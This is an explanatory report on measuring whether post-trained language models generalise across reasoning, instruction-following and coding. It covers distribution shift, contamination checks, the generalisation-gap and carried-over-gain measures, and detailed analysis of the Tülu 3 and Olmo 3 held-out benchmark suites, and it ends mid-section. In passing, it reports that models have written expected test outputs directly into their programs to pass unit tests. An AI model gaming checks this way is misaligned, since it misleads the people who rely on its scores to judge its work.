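# Evaluating whether aligned language models generalise across reasoning, instruction-following and coding

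## What it means for an aligned model to generalise

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers usually build one in two phases. They first train it to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the web. They then train it on far less material to answer questions, follow instructions and behave as they want. A model generalises when it applies what it learned in training to cases that training did not include. For the second phase, researchers want to know whether training has produced a broad ability, such as working through word problems, or a narrow one, such as handling the word problems in one collection. They test this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a fixed way of scoring the responses.

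### From base model to aligned model

The first phase yields a base model, which only continues text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the second phase, gives the example prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue the pattern with similar questions about Germany and Italy. After further training, the same model answers "Paris".

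Post-training is all training done after the base model is finished. In this report, an aligned language model is any model that has been through post-training, whether or not that training worked. Most post-training combines three methods.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In preference tuning, people or other models judge which of two whole responses to a prompt is better, and training makes the better kind more likely. Developers can do this by training a separate reward model to predict the judgements and then adjusting the language model to earn high rewards, often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the judged pairs. The newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR),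 has the model attempt problems whose results a program can check, and reinforces the attempts that succeed. RLVR requires a reliable way to recognise correct answers, but nobody has to write example answers for it.

The amount and order of training vary widely. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 started with roughly 10,000 SFT examples, while Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million. RLVR has since taken up a growing share of training compute. Several developers now train separate specialist models for different domains and then distil them into one; Kimi K3, for example, had nine specialists. Such a model is familiar with an uneven mix of tasks.

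Three skills recur throughout the research on generalisation, and an invented prompt for each will serve as a running example:

- Reasoning: "Pens cost £2 for a pack of three. How much do twelve pens cost?"
- Instruction-following: "Explain why the sky is blue in fewer than 50 words, without using the word 'light'."
- Coding: "Write a Python function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the second-largest distinct value."

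### Two senses of "alignment"

Aligning a model usually means training it to be helpful and to follow instructions. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) uses a more demanding definition, in which a system is aligned when it is "trying" to behave as some human intends, and takes that human to be the developer. A system aligned in this sense can still fail a task because it lacks the ability, and a system can pass every task in a test without having the aims its developer intended.

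Skill benchmarks test generalisation in the everyday sense. A correct price for twelve pens is evidence that the model can do the sum, but it doesn't show how the model would act if a correct answer conflicted with the developer's wishes. Failures are also ambiguous because, as Anwar and colleagues point out, a benchmark score does not distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that has failed to understand or adopt what people wanted. Safety training can also suppress an ability that remains in the model, so that a low score makes the ability seem absent.

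Even for instruction-following, the score for the blue-sky prompt measures only a word count and the absence of one word, so it doesn't show whether the model wants to obey. Establishing whether a model's aims and conduct carry over to new situations requires other evidence.

### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

The training distribution is the range of prompts, with their relative frequencies, that post-training draws on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, writes the broad mixture behind a model's first phase as

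$$P = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \alpha_j P_j$$

where each $P_j$ is one source of data and $\alpha_j$ is its share. The same notation suits post-training: *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) describes general-purpose SFT as training on a curated mixture of tasks, with a particular benchmark as the target. A small recipe might be 60% mathematics, 25% general requests and 15% code.

A prompt is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs from that mixture in a specified respect. A request for a French sonnet is OOD for a model whose post-training covered only mathematics, but not for a general assistant. Whether a benchmark is OOD therefore depends on the model, and can change when the model is trained further.

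Whether a model has generalised also depends on which stage of training the test data is compared with. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) reviewed 449 papers in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* and classified their experiments along five axes. One axis is where the shift in data occurs: the test data may differ from the pretraining data, from the data used in later training, or from both. This report compares test data with post-training data. A kind of problem that never came up in post-training may still have been common in the web text used to train the base model. In that case, success may show that post-training drew out an existing ability, rather than that an ability learned in post-training generalised.

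Hupkes and colleagues also give the standard formal description. Let $x$ be an input and $y$ the correct output. Their joint distribution factorises as

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

Under covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes between training and test while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same, so the questions are different but the same question would still have the same answer. Under label shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes while $p(x)$ stays the same. For example, "It doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. Under full shift, both change. A prompt that states the task ("Here is a mascara review; is it favourable?") turns most label shifts into changes of input, so with aligned models the interesting differences lie mainly in the prompts. These differences fall into roughly six kinds.

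| What changes | Post-training included | The test includes |
|---|---|---|
| The item, within a familiar type | Pens at three for £2 | Pencils at five for £3 |
| The wording | The pen problem as a plain question | The same problem inside a customer's rambling email |
| The rule | Word limits and forbidden words | A demand that each sentence begin with the last letter of the one before |
| The difficulty | One-step price problems | A price problem with discounts, tax and a dozen steps |
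| The skill | Mathematics only | The Python function |
| The setting | One prompt, one response | The same function, to be added to a large existing program over many steps with software tools |

The first row is the classical machine learning test, in which training and test items come from the same distribution. It can detect a model that has only memorised answers, but it does not test OOD generalisation.

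Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, give a good reason to count new wording as a real shift. Post-training data comes in separate chunks, each meant to instil one behaviour, and each chunk has accidental regularities, such as a link between a question's format and the sort of answer that follows. Models learn these regularities along with the intended behaviour. One result was a tendency to reject true facts presented in a particular question format, and the researchers found miscalibrated behaviour of this general kind in frontier models including Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.1.

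The rows overlap in practice. Harder problems are often less familiar, and unusual rules are usually harder to obey than common ones. A lower score on such a test does not by itself show which change caused it.

### Why outsiders can rarely say what is unfamiliar

Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" when researchers assume, without checking, that test data differs from training data. Outsiders who test closed models can seldom do more than assume this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40, and training data was among the most opaque topics. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported scores.

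Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, does not reveal what the model was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. California and the European Union require summaries of training data, as Orr (2026) explains in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, but a summary of sources does little to show whether the training set contained a near-copy of a particular algebra problem.

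A second kind of familiarity comes from the developer's decisions, even if no test item enters the training data. If a developer tries five data mixtures and keeps the one that scores best on a benchmark, that benchmark has shaped the model. Benchmarks whose scores guide such decisions are called development benchmarks, while held-out benchmarks are left unused until the decisions are final. Lambert writes that outsiders cannot know which public benchmarks were held out for a given commercial model, and adds that training on the practice problems published with a benchmark can be sensible for a company that does not track that benchmark, because the data is good.

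A cruder problem is contamination, where the training data contains test items or close copies of them. The usual remedy is to search the training data for runs of words that also occur in the test, but this misses paraphrases and translations. Anwar and colleagues cite a finding that blocking the original web sources of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, reduced its contamination by only 1.5%. They also cite evidence that contamination affects scores. GPT-4 solved popular online programming problems more often than obscure ones, but only among problems from before its training cut-off date.

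Outsiders can try to infer what a model was trained on by using its behaviour to give each text a membership score, which is meant to be higher for training data. *WildTrace* (2026) shows that these scores can mislead. It compared mathematics prompts with general question-answering prompts, none of which had been in the training data, and the scores separated the two groups by topic with an AUC of 0.95. (AUC is the chance that a random item from one group outscores a random item from the other, so 0.5 means no separation.)

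When a model's training data is unavailable, some researchers approximate it. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) uses a public database of master games to estimate which positions a model is likely to have seen, and compares them with randomly generated positions that almost certainly appear nowhere. The paper concedes that nobody can verify this sorting without the proprietary data, but argues that the likely error would understate the difference between the two groups, because a supposedly new position that had leaked into training would raise the score on new positions. Chess suits this approach unusually well because random positions are easy to generate and almost never recur. The most reliable approach is to train the model oneself. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small model on simple, machine-written stories that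 are assumed to contain no typos, so a typo at test time is almost certainly new to the model. This gives the researchers more control, but only in a toy setting.

### Two measures, and why they can disagree

The most common measure of generalisation is a subtraction. If $F$ is a model's score on familiar prompts and $U$ its score on unfamiliar ones, the generalisation gap is

$$G = F - U$$

It describes one model at one moment. It is therefore a poor guide to what a training step achieved, since the unfamiliar test may have been harder from the start. Carried-over gain compares the model before and after the step:

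$$r = \frac{U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}}}{F_{\text{after}} - F_{\text{before}}}$$

with $F$ now the score on a development benchmark and $U$ the score on the held-out benchmark paired with it. A value of 1 means the held-out score rose by as many points as the development score, and 0 means that it did not move.

Suppose two developers each add a round of RLVR on mathematics (the numbers are invented).

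| | Development, before → after | Held-out, before → after | Gap afterwards | Carried-over gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 → 60 | 10 → 28 | 32 points | 18/20 = 0.9 |
| Model B | 40 → 60 | 38 → 40 | 20 points | 2/20 = 0.1 |

Judged by the gap, Model A looks worse. Yet nearly all of its improvement carried over, and almost none of Model B's did. Model A's held-out test was simply hard, with a gap of 30 points before the training began. The two measures are linked by

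$$G_{\text{after}} = G_{\text{before}} + (1 - r)\,(F_{\text{after}} - F_{\text{before}})$$

For Model A that is 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 32, and for Model B it is 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20. Only the second term depends on the training step.

Carried-over gain also has weaknesses. Points on two different tests are not directly comparable, and a model that already scores near the top of one test has little room to improve on it. Contamination of the held-out test can inflate the ratio. The ratio is also unstable when the development gain is small. Lambert's 2026 lecture, *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, gives typical standard deviations between repeat runs of the same model of 1.48 points on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), 0.88 on IFEval (instruction following) and 0.25 on MATH (mathematics). If a training step adds two points to the development score and one to the held-out score, the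 ratio is 0.5, but noise of this size could easily change it to 0 or 1.

### How a response becomes a score

All of these quantities depend on how the responses are marked. For the pen problem, the natural method is to have a program extract the final answer from the response and compare it with the key, £8. One popular set of mathematics training data puts the answer in a typeset box and another puts it after the words "The answer is:", and Lambert warns that a score can drop sharply when the marking program looks for a format the model does not use. An unfamiliar test with an unfamiliar answer format can therefore produce a large gap without any loss of mathematical skill.

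For code, the marker runs the program on a set of inputs and checks the outputs; these checks are called unit tests. The function for the second-largest value should return 5 for the list 9, 5, 9, 2. Passing the tests is good evidence of working code but not proof, and Lambert lists cases in which models wrote the expected outputs directly into their programs. Because sampling is partly random, researchers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. The standard estimate takes a larger number of attempts, n, counts the c that pass, and computes for each problem

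$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

before averaging over problems. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn without replacement from the n, are all failures. With three passes in ten attempts, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. (Plugging the success rate of 0.3 into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ gives 0.83; that shortcut is biased, and on average comes out too low.) Pass@1 reflects how reliable a model is and pass@100 how far its abilities reach with many tries. More random sampling can lower the first and raise the second, so a generalisation gap at one value of k need not resemble the gap at another.

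A constraint checker suits the blue-sky prompt because both of the prompt's demands are verifiable constraints, meaning that a short program can test them, in this case by counting words and searching for "light". Somebody still has to decide whether "sunlight" breaks the rule, and whether a response that meets one of the two constraints earns half a mark or none. A checker is consistent and costs little to run, but it tests only the constraints, so forty words on an unrelated subject would pass.

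Researchers commonly use an LLM judge, a language model that grades a response or picks the better of two, for the rest, such as whether the explanation is correct and clear. Anwar and colleagues list known biases of these judges, which can favour a response because of its position in the pair, because it is longer, or because the judge wrote it. Post-training that only makes responses longer can therefore appear to improve their quality.

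*From Approximation to Emergence* treats a benchmark's scoring rule and judge as part of its definition, along with its prompts and formats. If a constraint checker marks the development benchmark and an LLM judge marks the held-out one, the gap between the two scores partly reflects the difference between the checker and the judge.

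## Benchmark suites with a development half and a held-out half

A pair of benchmarks can show whether training in one skill carried over to new tests of that skill. A general assistant has many skills, so developers test it with a suite, which is a collection of benchmarks covering several skills. The suite's developers must choose the skills, the tests for each, the wording of the prompts, how a program extracts answers from responses, and the formula that combines the scores into one. A few groups publish all of these choices along with their training data, so others can check how much the choices affect the results.

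### An early suite with no held-out half

In 2023, the developers of several open models claimed that their models were comparable to ChatGPT, usually based on a few tasks and an LLM judge. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, considered this evidence too narrow. They trained LLaMA, a family of base models from Meta, on each of twelve public SFT datasets and evaluated the resulting models on a single suite covering factual knowledge, reasoning, question answering in several languages, coding, open-ended requests and safety.

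No dataset was best at everything. Five different datasets came first on the six main tests, and most of them made the base model worse at something. These are some of the scores for the model with 13 billion parameters:

| Training data | Knowledge (MMLU) | Word problems (GSM8K) | Several languages (TyDiQA) | Coding (HumanEval) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.3 | 14.5 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – |
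| Step-by-step solutions (CoT) | 44.2 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
| Academic language tasks (Flan V2) | 50.6 | 20.0 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| Conversations shared by chatbot users (ShareGPT) | 49.3 | 27.0 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
| Mixture of seven datasets | 49.3 | 40.5 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

The mixture had the highest average, 45.2, although it came first on only two of the six tests.

To mark GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a program took the last number in the response as the answer. For BBH, a set of 23 hard reasoning tasks, it took the first word after "So the answer is", or the whole response if that phrase was missing. To save time, Wang and colleagues used only 200 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, so each problem was worth half a percentage point.

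They then averaged the benchmarks with equal weight, which gives more influence to tests on which models' scores vary widely. AlpacaEval scores ranged from 3.2 to 70.5, a far wider spread than on any other test. With AlpacaEval included, ShareGPT averages 42.0 and a mixture of human-written datasets averages 39.2. Without it, the human-written mixture scores higher, at 40.1 against 36.3. AlpacaEval also relies on an LLM judge, and the win rates of the 13-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in their responses.

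The suite had no held-out half. The researchers chose to combine datasets partly because of results on the same benchmarks they used to report the combination's score, so the suite could not show whether the mixture merely suited those tests.

### How Tülu 3 divided its suite

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), also at the Allen Institute for AI, addressed this problem. They post-trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. For each skill, they split the benchmarks into a development half and a held-out half, which they call "unseen".

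| Skill | Development half | Held-out half |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU, PopQA, TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro, GPQA |
| Reasoning | BBH, DROP | AGIEval English (questions from exams such as the SAT) |
| Mathematics | MATH (competition problems), GSM8K | DeepMind Mathematics (56 categories of problem) |
| Coding | HumanEval, HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench-Hard |
| Instruction-following | IFEval, AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval-OOD (like IFEval, with different constraints), HREF (eleven kinds of everyday request) |
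| Safety | Average of six tests | None |

While developing the models, the researchers constantly used development scores to choose between versions of a model, but did not look at held-out scores. They ran SFT on the 70-billion-parameter model (70B) three times with different random seeds, got development averages of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, and kept the best. For the final 8-billion-parameter model (8B), they saved the model at intervals during RLVR and chose among the saved versions by their scores on MATH and IFEval. The version with the highest score can owe it partly to luck, and luck on MATH won't raise its score on a held-out benchmark such as DeepMind Mathematics. A held-out half removes this kind of advantage, whether it comes from the choice of seed, data mixture or training algorithm.

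The six safety tests have no held-out counterpart. They mostly measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests, and two of them also check that it complies with harmless ones. The 8B model averaged 93.1 on them after SFT and 85.5 at the end of training. Without a held-out test, the suite can't show how far either the refusals or their partial loss extended to other kinds of request. It therefore provides much more evidence about whether skills generalise than about whether conduct does.

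The researchers also designed the held-out prompts separately from the development ones. They wanted the prompts to resemble what a real user might write and to give clear instructions about the form of the answer, and they tested them on models older than Tülu 3. The development prompt for MATH presents four solved problems as earlier turns of a conversation, before the problem to be solved. The held-out prompt for DeepMind Mathematics instead explains the task and the notation (such as "x**2" for powers) and gives three sample answers for the category, with no worked solutions. The marking program compares the response with the answer key as text, then uses algebra software to check whether they are mathematically equal.

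Prompt design had a large effect on scores. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 20.0 on DeepMind Mathematics with an older-style prompt full of solved examples, and 39.4 with the new prompt. A model trained from the same base with an earlier Tülu recipe fell from 21.7 to 13.6 with the new prompt. Because the paired benchmarks differ in prompt, marking and difficulty as well as content, the gain that carries over from the development benchmark to the held-out one is a better guide to generalisation than the raw gap between their scores.

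### Removing training data that overlaps the tests

A held-out half also needs protection against contamination. Lambert and colleagues tried several ways of finding test items in their training data. Comparing texts by meaning could in principle catch paraphrases, but they found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a different problem on the same topic. They settled on runs of eight tokens and applied the following rule:

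1. Compare prompts only, since developers often replace the responses in a training set.
2. Count a token in a test item as matched if it lies inside a run of eight tokens that also occurs in the training prompt.
3. Treat the test item as overlapping if a single training prompt matches more than half of its tokens.
4. Treat a training dataset as contaminated if it overlaps with more than 2% of the items in any benchmark, from either half.

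The pen problem shows how this works, if each word counts as one token. "Pens cost £2 for a pack of three. How much do twelve pens cost?" has 14 words. If the training data contains the same problem with "nine" in place of "twelve", the first eleven words are identical, so 11 of the 14 match and the rule catches the copy. If the training version instead has "four" in place of "three", the shared runs are only seven and six words long. These are too short to count as matches, so the rule misses the copy, as it easily can with short problems.

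The researchers discarded every dataset that overlapped with the held-out half. If a dataset overlapped only with the development half, they discarded it when doing so did not reduce performance much, and otherwise removed only the overlapping items. They removed 11.3% of NuminaMath-TIR, a public set of mathematics problems, because those items overlapped with MATH. Repeated rounds of removal lowered the development scores slightly.

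The search covered only the post-training prompts. Meta has not published the training data for the Llama 3.1 base models, and DeepMind Mathematics has been public since 2019, so the base models may have been trained on some of the test material. This would raise scores both before and after post-training, so it would affect the change between them less than the scores themselves.

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports overlap in finer detail than earlier work. It gives two figures for each benchmark: the number of items that share any 13-word run with the training text, and the largest share of any single item's eight-word runs that appears there. For SWE-bench Pro V2, a software engineering test, the figures are 0 items and 1.0%. The search included the training tasks' prompts, grading rubrics and supplied files. The paper also reports that no software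 training task came from the same code repository as a test task, which guards against familiarity with a repository that word matching could miss.

### What carried over from SFT to the final model

After finishing the Tülu 3 models, Lambert and colleagues tested the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of each on one development and one held-out benchmark per skill. The table gives the scores after SFT and after RLVR, with the change in brackets.

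| Skill | 8B, development | 8B, held-out | 70B, development | 70B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU, GPQA) | 65.9 → 68.2 (+2.3) | 31.9 → 35.7 (+3.8) | 78.9 → 83.1 (+4.2) | 43.3 → 48.0 (+4.7) |
| Reasoning (BBH, AGIEval) | 67.9 → 66.0 (−1.9) | 56.2 → 59.3 (+3.1) | 82.7 → 82.0 (−0.7) | 73.2 → 75.0 (+1.8) |
| Mathematics (MATH, DeepMind Mathematics) | 31.5 → 43.7 (+12.2) | 32.3 → 35.4 (+3.1) | 53.7 → 63.0 (+9.3) | 49.7 → 49.8 (+0.1) |
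| Coding (HumanEval, BigCodeBench-Hard) | 86.2 → 83.9 (−2.3) | 11.5 → 7.4 (−4.1) | 92.9 → 92.4 (−0.5) | 12.2 → 21.6 (+9.4) |
| Instruction-following (IFEval, IFEval-OOD) | 72.8 → 82.4 (+9.6) | 17.6 → 24.3 (+6.7) | 82.1 → 83.2 (+1.1) | 26.8 → 27.8 (+1.0) |
| Average | 64.9 → 68.8 (+3.9) | 29.9 → 32.4 (+2.5) | 78.1 → 80.7 (+2.6) | 41.0 → 44.4 (+3.4) |

The researchers conclude that their pipeline "generalizes well to unseen evaluations". The averages support this conclusion, since the held-out average rose at both model sizes and the final models had the highest or tied for it. Results on individual skills were more mixed.

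Instruction-following is the clearest success at 8B. The held-out score rose by 6.7 points and the development score by 9.6, so 70% of the gain carried over. At 70B both scores moved by about a point, which is too little to interpret. Knowledge improved on both tests at both sizes. Reasoning improved on the held-out test but slipped on the development test.

Mathematics is the clearest failure. It had the largest development gain at both sizes, but very little of that gain appeared on the held-out test. The carried-over gain is 0.25 at 8B and 0.01 at 70B. The MATH scores alone would suggest that SFT made the 70B model much better at mathematics, but its DeepMind Mathematics score is essentially unchanged.

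Lambert and colleagues write that the later stages of training still improved performance on the harder held-out tests for reasoning and coding. This holds for reasoning at both 8B and 70B, but for coding only at 70B. At 8B, the held-out coding score fell with each later stage, from 11.5 to 9.5 to 7.4.

BigCodeBench-Hard has only 148 problems, so each is worth about 0.7 points. The 8B model went from solving roughly 17 problems to 11, and the 70B model from 18 to 32. If we treat the problems as a random sample and the two scores as independent, the standard error of the change is about 3.4 points at 8B and 4.3 at 70B. The fall at 8B is then 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance. The rise at 70B is 2.2 standard errors, which is less likely to be chance but still could be. A problem-by-problem comparison would be more sensitive.

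The average held-out gain at 70B depends heavily on this one small coding test, which supplies 9.4 of the 17.0 points gained across the five held-out scores. Without coding in either half, the average held-out gain drops from 3.4 points to 1.9, while the average development gain rises from 2.6 to 3.5. "Generalizes" is a fair summary of the averages, but "well" is generous for mathematics.

All of these figures use the SFT model as the baseline, so they show only what DPO and RLVR added. Some of the development tests were also very similar to the training data. The RLVR prompts included GSM8K and MATH training problems and instructions with IFEval-style constraints, so gains on those benchmarks are partly gains on familiar material.

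### Where the mathematics gain went

Nearly all of the shortfall in mathematics arose during preference tuning. At 8B, DPO added 10.5 points on MATH but only 0.7 on the held-out test, DeepMind Mathematics. At 70B, it added 8.6 points on MATH and lowered the DeepMind Mathematics score by 0.3. At 8B, RLVR then added 1.7 points on MATH and 2.4 on DeepMind Mathematics. When the researchers varied the number of prompts in the preference data, more prompts raised average scores on both halves of the suite, but the two mathematics tests again followed different trends.

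Lambert and colleagues suspect that formatting was the main cause. MATH often calls for answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematical formulas, but DeepMind Mathematics does not. The trained models tended to write LaTeX anyway, both in their working and in the final answer. They say this often interfered with the reasoning, and it also caused the program that extracts answers to fail. For example, if the correct answer is 3/4, a model might write `\frac{3}{4}`, which a program that expects plain notation may not recognise.

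If LaTeX disrupts the model's working, the model is worse at solving problems that come in another format. If it only stops the marking program from recognising a correct answer, the model has solved the problem but lost the mark. The researchers do not report how many points were lost to each effect. Re-marking the same responses with a more tolerant program would give an estimate.

The marking also favoured the development half. While working with MATH, the developers noticed that models often ignored the requested format, so they made the marking program look for the answer in three ways, which sometimes raised scores by as much as 10 points. They had refined the marking of DeepMind Mathematics only on the responses of older models, which may have formatted their answers differently. Keeping the held-out half hidden prevents developers from adapting the model to the test or the marking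 to their own model, but it also means that nobody notices a mismatch between the marking and the model's answers until the end. Even so, writing LaTeX when the prompt asks for something else is a real fault. It is the kind that Murray and colleagues describe, in which a model reproduces a pattern from one batch of training data where it is unwanted.

### What individual datasets contributed

To find out which SFT data mattered, Lambert and colleagues retrained the 8B model several times, leaving out one data source each time. Two of these experiments had very different results.

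One experiment removed the "persona" data, which are prompts that GPT-4o wrote from the point of view of many invented people, such as a machine learning researcher, for variety. They include mathematics and Python problems and about 30,000 instructions with verifiable constraints. The other experiment removed the mathematics data, which made up about a third of all SFT prompts.

| Data | Development test: without → with | Held-out test: without → with | Carried-over gain |
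|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | IFEval: 53.6 → 72.8 (+19.2) | IFEval-OOD: 18.0 → 17.6 (−0.4) | about 0 |
| Mathematics | MATH: 23.5 → 31.5 (+8.0) | DeepMind Mathematics: 23.3 → 32.3 (+9.0) | 1.1 |

The persona data produced the largest development gain in the experiments but no gain on the held-out test. This is probably because the researchers wrote their constrained instructions around the 25 types of constraint in IFEval itself, and the model learned to obey those types. A model trained this way might handle a word limit like the one in the blue-sky prompt but do no better than before when asked to begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of data overfitted to the development tests in precise instruction-following, and to some extent in knowledge and reasoning.

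Data built around a test's own rules sometimes has broader effects. Preference tuning also used prompts with IFEval's types of constraint, and it raised the 8B model's IFEval-OOD score by 6.3 points. It used a lot of general chat data too, so it is unclear from this experiment which data caused the improvement.

The benefit of the SFT data carried over in full between MATH and DeepMind Mathematics, the same two tests on which DPO's gains were so lopsided. The tests therefore have enough in common for improvement on one to appear on the other, so the failure during preference tuning was specific to that stage. This fits the formatting explanation.

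Each of these experiments compares single training runs. When the researchers repeated 8B SFT with five seeds, the development average stayed between 59.8 and 60.1, so the choice of seed is unlikely to explain differences of 8, 9 or 19 points. Differences of a point or two on one benchmark are less reliable.

### Comparing Tülu 3 with other models

A held-out half can also be used to compare models, with more difficulty. Llama 3.1 Instruct is Meta's own post-trained version of the base models that Lambert and colleagues used, so the two differ only in their post-training. Averages over their published scores, leaving out safety because it has no held-out partner, are as follows:

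| | Development average | Held-out average |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 63.2 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 61.8 | 37.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 75.1 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 73.9 | 51.3 |

(*Tülu 3* prints a held-out average of 36.4 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but the seven scores listed beneath it average 37.4.)

At both sizes, Tülu 3 leads on the development half but trails on the held-out half. Its developers may have fitted it to the development tests, or Meta may have used some of the held-out tests during its own development. The researchers warn that they do not know whether Meta used GPQA, MMLU-Pro, AGIEval, DeepMind Mathematics or BigCodeBench in this way, and Meta's evaluations of Llama 3.1 did include GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

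The two new tests, IFEval-OOD and HREF, are more useful here because Meta could not have trained on benchmarks that did not yet exist. Llama leads on both tests at both sizes. The HREF result is open to doubt because a Llama 3.1 model judged most of the tasks, and LLM judges can favour their own writing. A program rather than an LLM scores IFEval-OOD, where Llama leads by 1.8 points at 8B and 6.7 at 70B. Tülu 3 8B had led by 1.8 points on the original IFEval. Leaked tests therefore cannot explain the whole reversal, although a lead of 1.8 points is small.

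Lambert and colleagues describe Tülu 3's held-out results as generally comparable to those of the other models, and often between them. This is accurate, because Hermes 3, a third model from the same base, scored lower than the other two, with held-out averages of 30.7 and 43.1. But Tülu 3 would have ranked first on the development half alone.

### Olmo 3 and later suites

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, had a larger task because the Allen Institute built this family of models from scratch, including the base models. They chose a suite of 43 tests for the base models more systematically than earlier teams had. They collected about 23,000 benchmark scores from 70 other models and grouped tests on which the models ranked in a similar order, then moved some tests by hand so that each group had a common format. Averaging scores within groups such as mathematics, code and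 science questions keeps a skill with many benchmarks from dominating the total.

The researchers also looked for tests too noisy to guide decisions. They ran the last 50 saved versions of an earlier model, which should have had almost the same abilities, and compared the variation in their scores with the differences between ten separate models. On a useful test, scores differ more between models than from one saved version to the next. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was dropped because models tended to swing between favouring yes and favouring no. The researchers kept CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict what a program will do, but reported it separately so that its noise would not dominate the average for code.

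Small trial models do little better than chance on hard tests, so the researchers measured the probability that these models assigned to the correct answer. That probability can rise well before a model starts to answer correctly.

The held-out half for the base models consisted of MMLU-Pro, DeepMind Mathematics, BBH and the coding test LBPP. Ettinger and colleagues state that they did not run Olmo 3 on these benchmarks before release. The results suggest that much of the improvement over the previous generation, OLMo 2, was real. The 32-billion-parameter base model beat OLMo 2 by 8.0 points on the mathematics group and by 7.6 on the held-out DeepMind Mathematics.

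A suite with only one held-out test per skill can produce odd results. Among twelve smaller base models, Gaperon 8B had the lowest score on the development group of mathematics tests, 16.9, but the second-highest on the held-out test, DeepMind Mathematics, 34.1.

For post-training, Ettinger and colleagues report scores on a single list of benchmarks after each stage. The list covers mathematics (MATH, two years of the AIME competition, OMEGA), reasoning (BBH, ZebraLogic, AGIEval), coding (HumanEval+, MBPP+, LiveCodeBench), instruction-following (IFEval, IFBench), knowledge (MMLU, PopQA, GPQA), chat and safety. They added harder tests and removed those that repeat runs showed to be noisy, along with saturated ones, on which models already scored so high that further progress would barely show. The list omits GSM8K, a development benchmark in Tülu 3, on which Tülu 3 70B had already scored 93.5.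 All models used the same sampling settings and could generate up to about 32,000 tokens per response. Testing took 10 to 20% of the computing budget while the researchers were developing the recipe on the smaller model.

Several benchmarks moved between the development and held-out halves after Tülu 3. GPQA and AGIEval, held out in 2024, became part of the regular post-training suite for Olmo 3. BBH, a development benchmark for Tülu 3, was held out for the Olmo 3 base models but returned to regular use in post-training. DeepMind Mathematics was held out again, but several of the Olmo 3 researchers had also worked on Tülu 3 and knew from that project how models lost marks on it. A test starts to lose its held-out status when its results are published, even if nobody trains on it, because later developers know what it contains and which mistakes lower the score.

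Other developers use the label "held-out" more loosely. Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from a group of Swiss institutions, has an evaluation suite of roughly 50 tasks. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, tried to reproduce other models' published scores on each test before adopting it, and left out tests where this failed or where the evaluation program could not extract answers reliably. They also kept a "held-out" set to detect overfitting, but they monitored it during development. This gives earlier warning than Tülu 3's rule. However, if a poor score on the held-out set leads the developers to change the training, the set has partly become a development benchmark.

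Even a recent exam can contain a question that a model has already trained on. Xu and colleagues had to exclude the first problem of AIME 2026 from one experiment because it appeared in their training data, a public collection of mathematics problems from the year before.

A benchmark can also keep the label "held-out" after the practice that justified it has ended. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports results for a small base model under the headings "Dev Benchmarks" and "Held-out Evals", using the list of tests from the 2024 report on OLMo 2. The division reflects which tests OLMo 2's developers had set aside for their own model. The held-out tests include GSM8K, which has been public since 2021 and which Tülu 3's developers used to guide their decisions in 2024.

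## Altered and newly written mathematics and coding problems

Withholding a benchmark works only until developers start to use it. Researchers can instead alter the problems in an old test, or write new ones that closely resemble them, and compare a model's scores on the two versions. A lower score on the new version could mean that the model had memorised the old one. But the new problems might also be harder, badly worded, or too few for the difference to be meaningful. Each way of making a variant rules out only some of these explanations.

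### New numbers and irrelevant clauses

The earlier pen problem was "Pens cost £2 for a pack of three. How much do twelve pens cost?" The usual solution divides 12 by 3 to get four packs, then multiplies by £2 to get £8.

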